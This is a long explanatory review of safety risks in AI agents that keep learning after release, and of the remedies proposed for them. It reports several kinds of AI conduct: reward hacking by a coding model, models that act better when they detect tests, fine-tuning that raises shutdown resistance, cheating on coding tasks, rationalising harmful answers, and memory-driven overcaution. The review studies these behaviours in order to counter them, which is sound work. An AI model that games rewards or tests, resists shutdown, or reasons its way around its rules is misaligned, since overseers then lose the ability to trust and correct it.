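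Composer reads files and runs commands by sending structured requests to another program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid request. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, since this let it avoid a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Part of Composer's reward also depended on the edits it made, and the reward never penalised it for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward gave it no incentive to stop. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

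Both are examples of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The second is harder to spot because a single clarifying question looks conscientious. Neither shows that Composer's values changed more generally, since it may only have learned two bad habits specific to its work.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but they argue that the hacking is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when the work isn't done. This argument is good for failures that users notice but much weaker for behavior they like, such as a confident summary that leaves out a failed test. The more users trusted that summary, the higher the model's reward would be.

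In an interview in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated training environment from a real one, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Live training avoids this problem, but Cursor still has to test each new version before releasing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better there than with customers.

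Training data can also affect a widely used model in ways its developer doesn't expect. Ye and colleagues report that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this after releasing the model and used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8. Anthropic had chosen this data itself and trained on it before release, whereas a company that trains on whatever its customers do has less control over what the model learns.

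Some jobs also reward bad behavior. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that people who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time. The post also mentions an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Improving at this task would make the agent better at helping someone deceive a teacher.

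### Forgetting as a rival explanation

An agent's values can get worse even when its world model doesn't change, because new training can overwrite weights set by earlier training. If value training comes last and is fairly shallow, its effects may be overwritten first. Shao and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, which would account for why SEAgent lost its caution about phishing while getting better at using a computer.

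Fine-tuning on facts can cause uneven forgetting. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes training three models on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from two subject areas and testing them on five general benchmarks. On the four that required written answers, scores fell by 35 points on average. On the fifth, MMLU, a general-knowledge test scored by the probability the model assigned to each option, scores stayed within three points of the original.

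The models kept what they knew but lost much of their ability to answer well. The training answers were short, and the models began to give short answers on every kind of task. On one set of reasoning problems, the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. When a user asked for a letter in lowercase, a fine-tuned model wrote a single sentence and ignored the lowercase instruction.

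Following an instruction about capitals isn't a value in any important sense. But if refusing to help with a crime is the same sort of learned habit, an agent that trained on a company's files could learn the new facts well and lose that habit. Its values would then have weakened while its world model improved, without an ontology change or even a surprising fact. This wouldn't support premise 4, because the agent wouldn't have failed to apply its values to new concepts.

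When a model forgets its trained refusals, it can also appear to have gained a new motive. In the human study by Ye and colleagues, 67% of the fine-tuning datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down, although most were designed to produce other behavior. Ye and colleagues suspect that the original model answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers and stock refusals, and that almost any fine-tuning made it more willing to discuss the subject. A tester who saw only the result might conclude that the model had started to value its own survival.

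But forgetting can't easily explain emergent misalignment. Training on the same insecure code should overwrite about as much with or without a note about a security course, yet models became broadly misaligned only when the note was missing. Berczi and colleagues changed no weights, so their model hadn't lost any of its training.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data have in common, and that exist before fine-tuning. Pushing the original model's activity along these directions made it misaligned without any fine-tuning. Stronger pushes had a greater effect, with the misalignment rate reaching 45.4%. Fine-tuning seems to use a capacity for misalignment that the model already had.

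The two explanations may also combine. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that fine-tuning can push the Assistant towards a darker character, but proposes that it can also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. This damage would be a kind of forgetting in which the model loses a skill rather than a value.

The difference affects how a developer should repair an agent. If the agent has forgotten its value training, more of the same training should help. If it has inferred that it is a different sort of character, the developer may need to change what the data implies about who is speaking, as the security-course version did. If its world model has changed in a way that makes its old values hard to apply, repeating the old training might teach it the right answers only to the questions that training covered.

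### Updating weights with less damage

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to repeat some old lessons along with the new ones. *InstructReplay* does this by replaying assistant turns, ordinary answers of the kind the model should keep giving, while the model learns new facts. In the letter example, the model still wrote the letter it would have written before the training. The method addresses the right problem, but it was evaluated on general benchmarks, which don't test whether the model kept its values. A model could pass MMLU and correctly write a letter in lowercase even if the letter asked a pensioner for her bank details.

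Some other methods have been tested on behavior closer to values. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how far an unwanted trait, such as giving unsafe advice or flattering users, spreads from the subject a model trained on to another subject. For each pair of subjects, the two rates turn out to be closely related:

probit(rate in the new subject) ≈ a × probit(rate in the training subject) + b

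The probit function stretches percentages near 0% and 100% so that a straight line can fit them, and a and b depend on the pair of subjects. Roughly the same line held across model families, sizes and common training settings. It also held when the training penalised large changes to the model, which is a standard way to reduce forgetting. So gentler training may reduce the spread of a trait only by teaching the model less of it.

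Restricting the update to part of the network could break this link. When training changed only the last three layers, the model could keep what it had learned in the training subject without the unsafe behavior spreading to other subjects. This is one of the more promising results for agents that learn during deployment, but it may not help with the learning that premise 2 describes. Changing the last few layers may be enough to teach a new style of answer, but learning a new concept that changes how a model understands what it reads would probably require changes to earlier layers.

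Another approach is to prevent misalignment during training. In the persona-subspace study, removing those shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing them from the weight updates left the rate at 26.6%. Editing the weights after training didn't remove the disposition either, so a developer would have to know in advance which directions to block. That may be possible for a villainous character that appears in many kinds of bad data, but it is less likely for a value that goes wrong in some new way.

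A developer could instead try to screen the data before training on it. Ye and colleagues gave 64 of their datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to choose, from a list of eight behaviors, one that each dataset would produce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A version of GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered that a model would resist shutdown, which was true of most of the datasets. It picked the behavior that the dataset was designed to produce only 57% of the time, though with eight options that is still far better than chance. A company that updates a model every five hours would need automatic screening anyway.

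## Can value feedback reach what agents learn after release?

Developers can give agents value feedback after release by retraining a model's values after each weight update, and by reading an agent's notes and deleting the bad ones. The second half of premise 3 therefore describes developers' usual practice more than a hard limit on what they can do. However, no experiment has shown that such methods keep an agent's values steady through months of real work. In the closest laboratory test, models kept learning to break their rules even while researchers were rewarding them for following those rules.

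### Repeating value training

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies could require ongoing character training for agents whose weights change on the job. Character training is value training that aims to give a model a consistent character, often the one described in its constitution. The company would give the model a small amount of this training every day before redeploying it. In Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer, this step could easily fit between training on users' reactions and testing the result.

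There is some reason to think value feedback could reach what agents learn after release. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward beneficial traits. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside its training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The Decoder, an AI news site, emphasised that the amount of this training was small.

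An agent's job might reward the opposite behavior every day, though. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) created this conflict on purpose in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking one of the rules.

In the first experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and had caught up by step 120. When the researchers also rewarded adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts throughout training, the rate at step 120 was 65%, so the value feedback slowed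 the damage but didn't prevent it.

The second experiment used coding tasks in which the model could cheat. Questions about the constitution, including some about gaming a metric, made up about a quarter of the training. Adding them did not reduce cheating on new coding tasks. But the questions were single exchanges, while the cheating took place over many steps with tools. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that value training inside such tasks might work better.

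The experiment used one fairly small model, and it was a harsher test than most jobs because every coding task allowed cheating. Some of the trained character also survived, as the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short written tasks unlike the coding ones.

When the character-trained models gave harmful answers, they usually kept the rule against harm but narrowed what it covered, as if Herd's agent had decided that fewer beings were people. This bears on premise 4. In 92% of these answers, the reasoning written beforehand included an argument that the rule didn't apply, compared with 34% of the original model's harmful answers. In one case, a shiv, a makeshift knife, was described as "just a small weapon". In another, a question about using stolen credit cards was allowed because nobody would be physically hurt.

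A daily lesson that repeated the rule would probably do little for such a model, because it already accepts the wording. Reminding the models of their constitution didn't restore their refusals. Developers would have to correct the concept, for instance with examples of what counts as serious harm in the agent's current work. The models' arguments were at least visible, so a monitor could look for an agent that is arguing that its rules don't apply.

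Small doses of character training may also be too weak to work. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a Gemma model needed more than about two million tokens of character training before it improved. If an agent received 50,000 tokens a day, a figure made up for illustration, reaching two million would take 40 days, assuming the doses add up. Throughout that time, the agent would also be learning from its job, which would pull it in a separate direction.

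A repaired model can also look better than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when its instructions resembled the original coding data, it still gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers on two of the eight questions. A company that gave its agent this kind of corrective training every day could likewise see good test scores while the agent behaved worse at work.

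### Reading what agents write down

Notes in plain language allow more direct value feedback. If an agent has written that its user never wants to be asked for confirmation, the user can change the sentence. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore hopes that future agents will look much like Claude Code, with memories that people can edit and roll back. It expects that in practice agents will learn through both text and weight updates, and recommends work on any method that makes it efficient to keep more of the learning in text.

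One such method is prompt optimization, in which a second model uses an agent's answers and the rewards they earned to write better instructions for it. Because the instructions are text, people can read what the agent has learned. Biddulph and Carroll, who introduced the method, acknowledge that it doesn't match reinforcement learning on the weights, and that one set of instructions can't hold every useful strategy. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests combining the two methods, using text instructions for the updates that matter most for safety.

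People can't read everything that a large number of agents write, so other models would have to do nearly all the checking. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, built a cheap way to do it for skill files, the documents that tell an agent how to do particular jobs. A text-embedding model turns each version of a file into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program subtracts the old list from the new one and scales the result to a standard length, which gives the direction of the edit, d. It then calculates a score:

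score = d · w + b

Here w is the direction that represents some trait, and b is a constant. Leshin and colleagues fitted both to 68 pairs of files labelled for one trait, a tendency to seek out sensitive data. On pairs left out of the fitting, the score had the right sign 91.2% of the time. Fixed rules that searched for suspicious words were right for 63.2%, partly because they couldn't distinguish an instruction to protect passwords from an instruction to collect them. GPT-5.4 got every pair right, but it costs more to run and is harder to audit.

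These edits were easy cases because the researchers wrote each one to make the skill clearly better or worse. The note that led a customer-service agent to hand out refunds would have looked like an ordinary observation about customers. Someone can catch a note like that only by seeing what the agent does with it.

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) uses a suitable test. It freezes an agent's memory, removes a single entry, and compares the agent's later work with and without it, repeating each comparison five times. The same procedure with tests of honesty or caution would show which notes change an agent's values in practice. It would be slow, however. With ten test tasks and a memory of 200 notes, the runs with one note missing would come to:

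200 × 10 × 5 = 10,000

Testing one note at a time would also miss any harm that two notes do only in combination.

### Rules for what an agent may store

A company could also stop some notes from reaching the memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), which puts a layer of software between an agent and its memory. One problem it addresses is distortion through repeated summarising. For example, a user says she likes mildly spicy food. A later summary says she likes spicy food, the next says she loves very spicy food, and eventually the agent recommends ghost pepper wings.

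SSGM compares each proposed note with a protected set of core facts and rejects the note if it contradicts them. When the agent later searches its memory, the software leaves out anything that the current user has no right to see, along with anything that has gone stale. It measures staleness with a formula for relevance:

relevance = exp(−(t ÷ η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last used the note, η sets how quickly notes lose relevance, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With made-up values of η = 30 days and κ = 1, a note would keep about 14% of its relevance after 60 days without use. Decay at this rate would remove the false note about Redis, but it might also remove a warning that matters only once a year.

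The design also keeps a permanent log of what the agent saw and heard, which nobody can edit. Every N updates, the software corrects the working memory against this log. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error could reach T × ε after T updates without correction, but regular corrections keep it near N × ε. For example, if ε is 0.001, the error could reach 1 after 1,000 uncorrected updates, but correcting the memory every 50 updates would hold it to about 0.05.

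This bound assumes that each correction removes nearly all the accumulated error, which is the difficult part. SSGM is a theoretical design, and Lam and colleagues present its benefits as hypotheses for others to test. They also expect it to have drawbacks. The checks would slow every save, and a strict gate might reject a user's new address because it contradicts the old one.

SSGM would probably protect facts better than values, because a note can change what an agent prefers without contradicting anything. A note that refunds earned high ratings in the simulation would pass, because it is true and matches the log. "People includes some AIs" would also pass, unless the core facts already included a definition of "people". Developers could add that definition, but they would have to guess in advance which concept the agent would revise.

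### Limits on change, and rollback

Another approach is to limit how much an agent can change overall, rather than judge each change. Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests requiring deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation.

Penalizing a model during training for moving away from its original version seems to help. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer et al., 2026) reports that such a penalty substantially reduced both persona drift and the loss of resistance to attacks, and that the choice of training method mattered more as the amount of training grew. In *Selective Generalization*'s tests with a dataset of bad medical advice, mixing in examples of aligned behavior slightly worsened the model's general alignment. A distance penalty limited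 the damage better, which is evidence against relying on regularly mixing in such examples alone.

Stopping training early may also help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, and it appeared after the model had nearly finished learning its task. In the paper's medical experiments, stopping early kept the model from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases. But an agent that keeps learning after release has no obvious point at which to stop.

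The trouble with any such limit is that the distance between two models is a poor measure of the difference in their values. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and an update lowers the chance of refusing it from 99% to 1%. Treating refusal as a simple yes or no, the Kullback–Leibler divergence for that request is about 4.5, which averages out to:

4.5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00045

Suppose a different update only changes how often the model opens with "Hello", from 50% of the time to 90%. That adds about 0.37 to the distance on every request, roughly 800 times as much. A limit loose enough to allow the greeting would also allow the loss of refusals. Developers could measure distance on dangerous requests alone, but they would again need to know in advance which requests to check.

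Barez also suggests separating the parts of a model responsible for safe behavior from the parts that learn. Chan raises a similar idea in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, using the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web. Experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge, while logic and fundamental values are near the centre and rarely change. Chan asks whether developers could build an unchanging core into a model, and how flexible its values should be.

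Freezing an agent's core would protect its values from being overwritten, but it could make an ontological crisis more likely. The diamond maximizer failed even though its goal was stable, because its model of physics changed. An agent with a frozen core would still need a way to connect its old values to its new concepts.

If prevention fails, developers can restore an earlier version of the model or wipe the agent's memory. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose automatic circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when an agent becomes hard to predict.

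Rolling back an update leaves any problems in the earlier version in place. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, recounts how OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. According to the post, the restored version still contributed to serious harm to some users. The case also shows that user feedback isn't always value feedback, since people rated flattery highly.

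Deleting an agent's notes may not erase everything it has learned. Mallen points out that shared codebases and workplace chats can act as long-term memory. An agent that has left comments throughout a company's code will read them again after its own notes are gone.

### Why tests before release go out of date

All these remedies depend on noticing that something has changed. Barez uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show why this is hard. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

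Over six months, CodeBot learns a lot about attacks from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also learns that users who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, so it gives in more often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and be more careful when it sees them. Nobody attacked CodeBot, but the evaluators' report no longer describes how it behaves.

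Barez applies this argument to weight updates and not to memory, because a company can delete a harmful document. SE-Agent's results suggest that this distinction is too sharp. The agent's refusals fell by nearly half with its weights unchanged, so testing it without its notes would not have shown the drop.

Pacchiardi and colleagues put the general point in a formula. An agent's output depends on its input x and on its internal state z, which includes its memories and weights:

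output ~ p(· | z, x)

A frozen system has the same state for every user on every day, so testers only have to vary the input. An agent that learns has a different state for each user, and that state changes after each session. Tests before release sample many inputs but only the starting state.

According to Chan, two large families of safety methods assume that the model stays still. One is testing on benchmarks and by simulated attack, which developers report in the "model card" that accompanies a release. The other is value training by reinforcement learning. Developers do both before release, and both cost too much to repeat constantly. In Chan's scenario of 500 companies whose models update every minute, the number of new versions each day would be:

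500 × 60 × 24 = 720,000

An agent that learns from repeated tests may get better at them without getting safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose switching off learning during tests. This stops the agent from learning directly from the tests, but the results could still influence it if developers choose updates by their scores.

### Testing an agent with a past

Testers could write months' worth of synthetic memories, load them into an agent before release, and run the usual tests. Mallen thinks they could make such a memory as large as a real one but doubts that it would be realistic. In a real memory, each note influences which notes the agent writes next, and some ideas survive hundreds of rounds of summarising while others disappear. Synthetic memories written all at once haven't gone through this process.

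Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest building up an agent's history in a sandbox, where it works with simulated users over many sessions. Testers would periodically pause its learning and measure what it can do and what it tends to do. They could then train a second model on these histories to forecast how a real agent will change.

The forecasts might fail, as long-range weather forecasts do, if a tiny difference in an early note leads to a very different agent later. An agent might also settle into one of several stable patterns, only some of which appear in the sandbox. Even many good histories can't rule out a bad pattern, though a single bad history proves that one exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend finding out how serious these problems are in current products, then designing agents whose learning is easier to predict.

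Regular tests of real agents avoid the problem of realism, but they are expensive, and Mallen notes that a company's auditors may already be busy with its next model. The tests also need careful timing. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a single score after a long history shows little about when a change happened or whether it later reversed. Better evidence comes from testing the same ability before the agent learns something, straight afterwards, and again after a controlled update. Comparing the agent with a matched one whose memory has been reset would show how much of the change came from memory.

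Some cheaper tests might survive a changing world. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks that an irrelevant change to a request leaves the answer alone:

if the agent answers x with y, it should also answer f(x) with y

Traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey the current laws at night just as it does during the day, and a tester can check this without knowing the new laws. For the refund agent, f could add a promise of a five-star rating to the request. If the promise changed the agent's decision, the tester would have found the problem without deciding what the right refund policy was. The method would miss an agent that had changed its idea of who counts as a person and applied the new idea consistently.

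To find that kind of change, testers would have to alter an agent's concepts deliberately. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes training a model to believe that explorers have discovered a new kind of animal on the Pitcairn Islands, then checking whether it values that animal's life as it values other animals' lives. Testers could also train a model only on old texts, tell it about a later breakthrough in philosophy, and see whether it works out the moral implications. These experiments would address premise 4 much more directly than refusal tests do.

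Barez hopes that evaluators will eventually examine the model's internals. If they knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check after every update that those features still worked, and perhaps catch a problem before the model's behavior changed. But existing methods mostly describe a fixed model, and nobody can yet run such a check reliably on one that keeps changing.

### How learning after release could help

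Continual learning could also improve an agent's values. When developers see a deployed agent misapply a value, they can correct it on that case, and the correction will last. The help-desk agent that protected a stuck copy of another AI would need to be told only once who its developers meant by "people". This resembles the child with the sandwich more than ordinary training does, because the feedback arrives while the concept is changing.

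In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey of safety researchers, respondents mentioned easier fixes for minor misalignment among the possible benefits. One suggested fix was to put labelled examples of good and bad behavior into an agent's memory. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in agents that remembered refusing harmful tasks, which stayed much safer but also became too cautious.

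Readable memories would let monitors see what an agent believes as well as what it does. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, and would be harder to fake. That seems plausible, though less so if the agent expects someone to read its notes.

Memory might also make agents' reports about themselves more useful. Some researchers train models to confess to bad behavior. But the software running a model often discards its reasoning after each answer, so the model may have to explain an action without access to the reasoning behind it. An agent that remembered its reasoning could give a better account, if it was honest.

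These benefits depend on whether learning methods that work for skills also work for values, a question that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* leaves open. Feedback is easier to get for skills, because a coding agent can find out within minutes whether a program runs. But somebody has to judge whether its summary of the work was honest, and a user may never notice that it wasn't.

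The study by Khursheed and colleagues suggests that the learning method may not be the main obstacle. Character training that included reinforcement learning taught the models the constitution quite well, and further reinforcement learning then taught them to cheat. The models didn't apply what they had learned in conversation about not gaming a metric when they were coding, but they did carry cheating from one set of coding tasks to new ones. If that holds more widely, value feedback has to be given during the agent's work, where it is hardest to supply.

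Researchers disagree about how much value feedback an agent will need after release. In the survey, eight of the nine people who answered the question expected agents that learn continually to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected that reflection to cause significant drift in the first agents capable of transforming the economy.

### What the law and company policies require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose between job applicants. If these systems keep learning after release, their providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The notes an agent saves are outputs that later become inputs, so the rule fits memory quite well, but it covers bias and not values in general.

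High-risk systems also need an assessment before release and a new one after any "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

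Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and learns what each employer needs, which the provider could plan for. If the agent also learned to mark down people with career gaps, that unplanned change could well require a new assessment, but someone would have to notice it first. The Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, which helps only if their tests measure what changed.

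Barez overstates the case in saying that current rules, including the AI Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment, since the Act has provisions on continued learning. The criticism is fairer when applied to how those provisions work, because a provider has to describe in advance what an agent will learn from experiences nobody has had yet. In any case, most coding assistants aren't high-risk systems under the Act.

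Barez recommends that evaluation reports come with an expiry date, that developers log what their models learn, and that auditors get continuing access. Without these measures, if a model caused harm after a million conversations, investigators would struggle to tell whether the cause was its original training or what it learned later. It would also be unclear whether the model still counted as the same version.

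When Mallen looked at the question in 2025, no frontier AI company had, to his knowledge, mentioned the spread of misaligned values through memory in its published safety policy or research. Some products have relevant safeguards, such as Cursor's tests before each release and Anthropic's option to review what its dreaming process saves. But these safeguards don't commit a company to retest an agent once it has accumulated a certain amount of memory.

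*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies may keep the models that learn with the fewest restrictions for internal use, and release snapshots of them as often as testing allows. Customers would then get models close to the frozen ones that current methods were built for. The agents whose values had the most opportunity to change would work inside the companies that make them, where rules about products on the market apply least.
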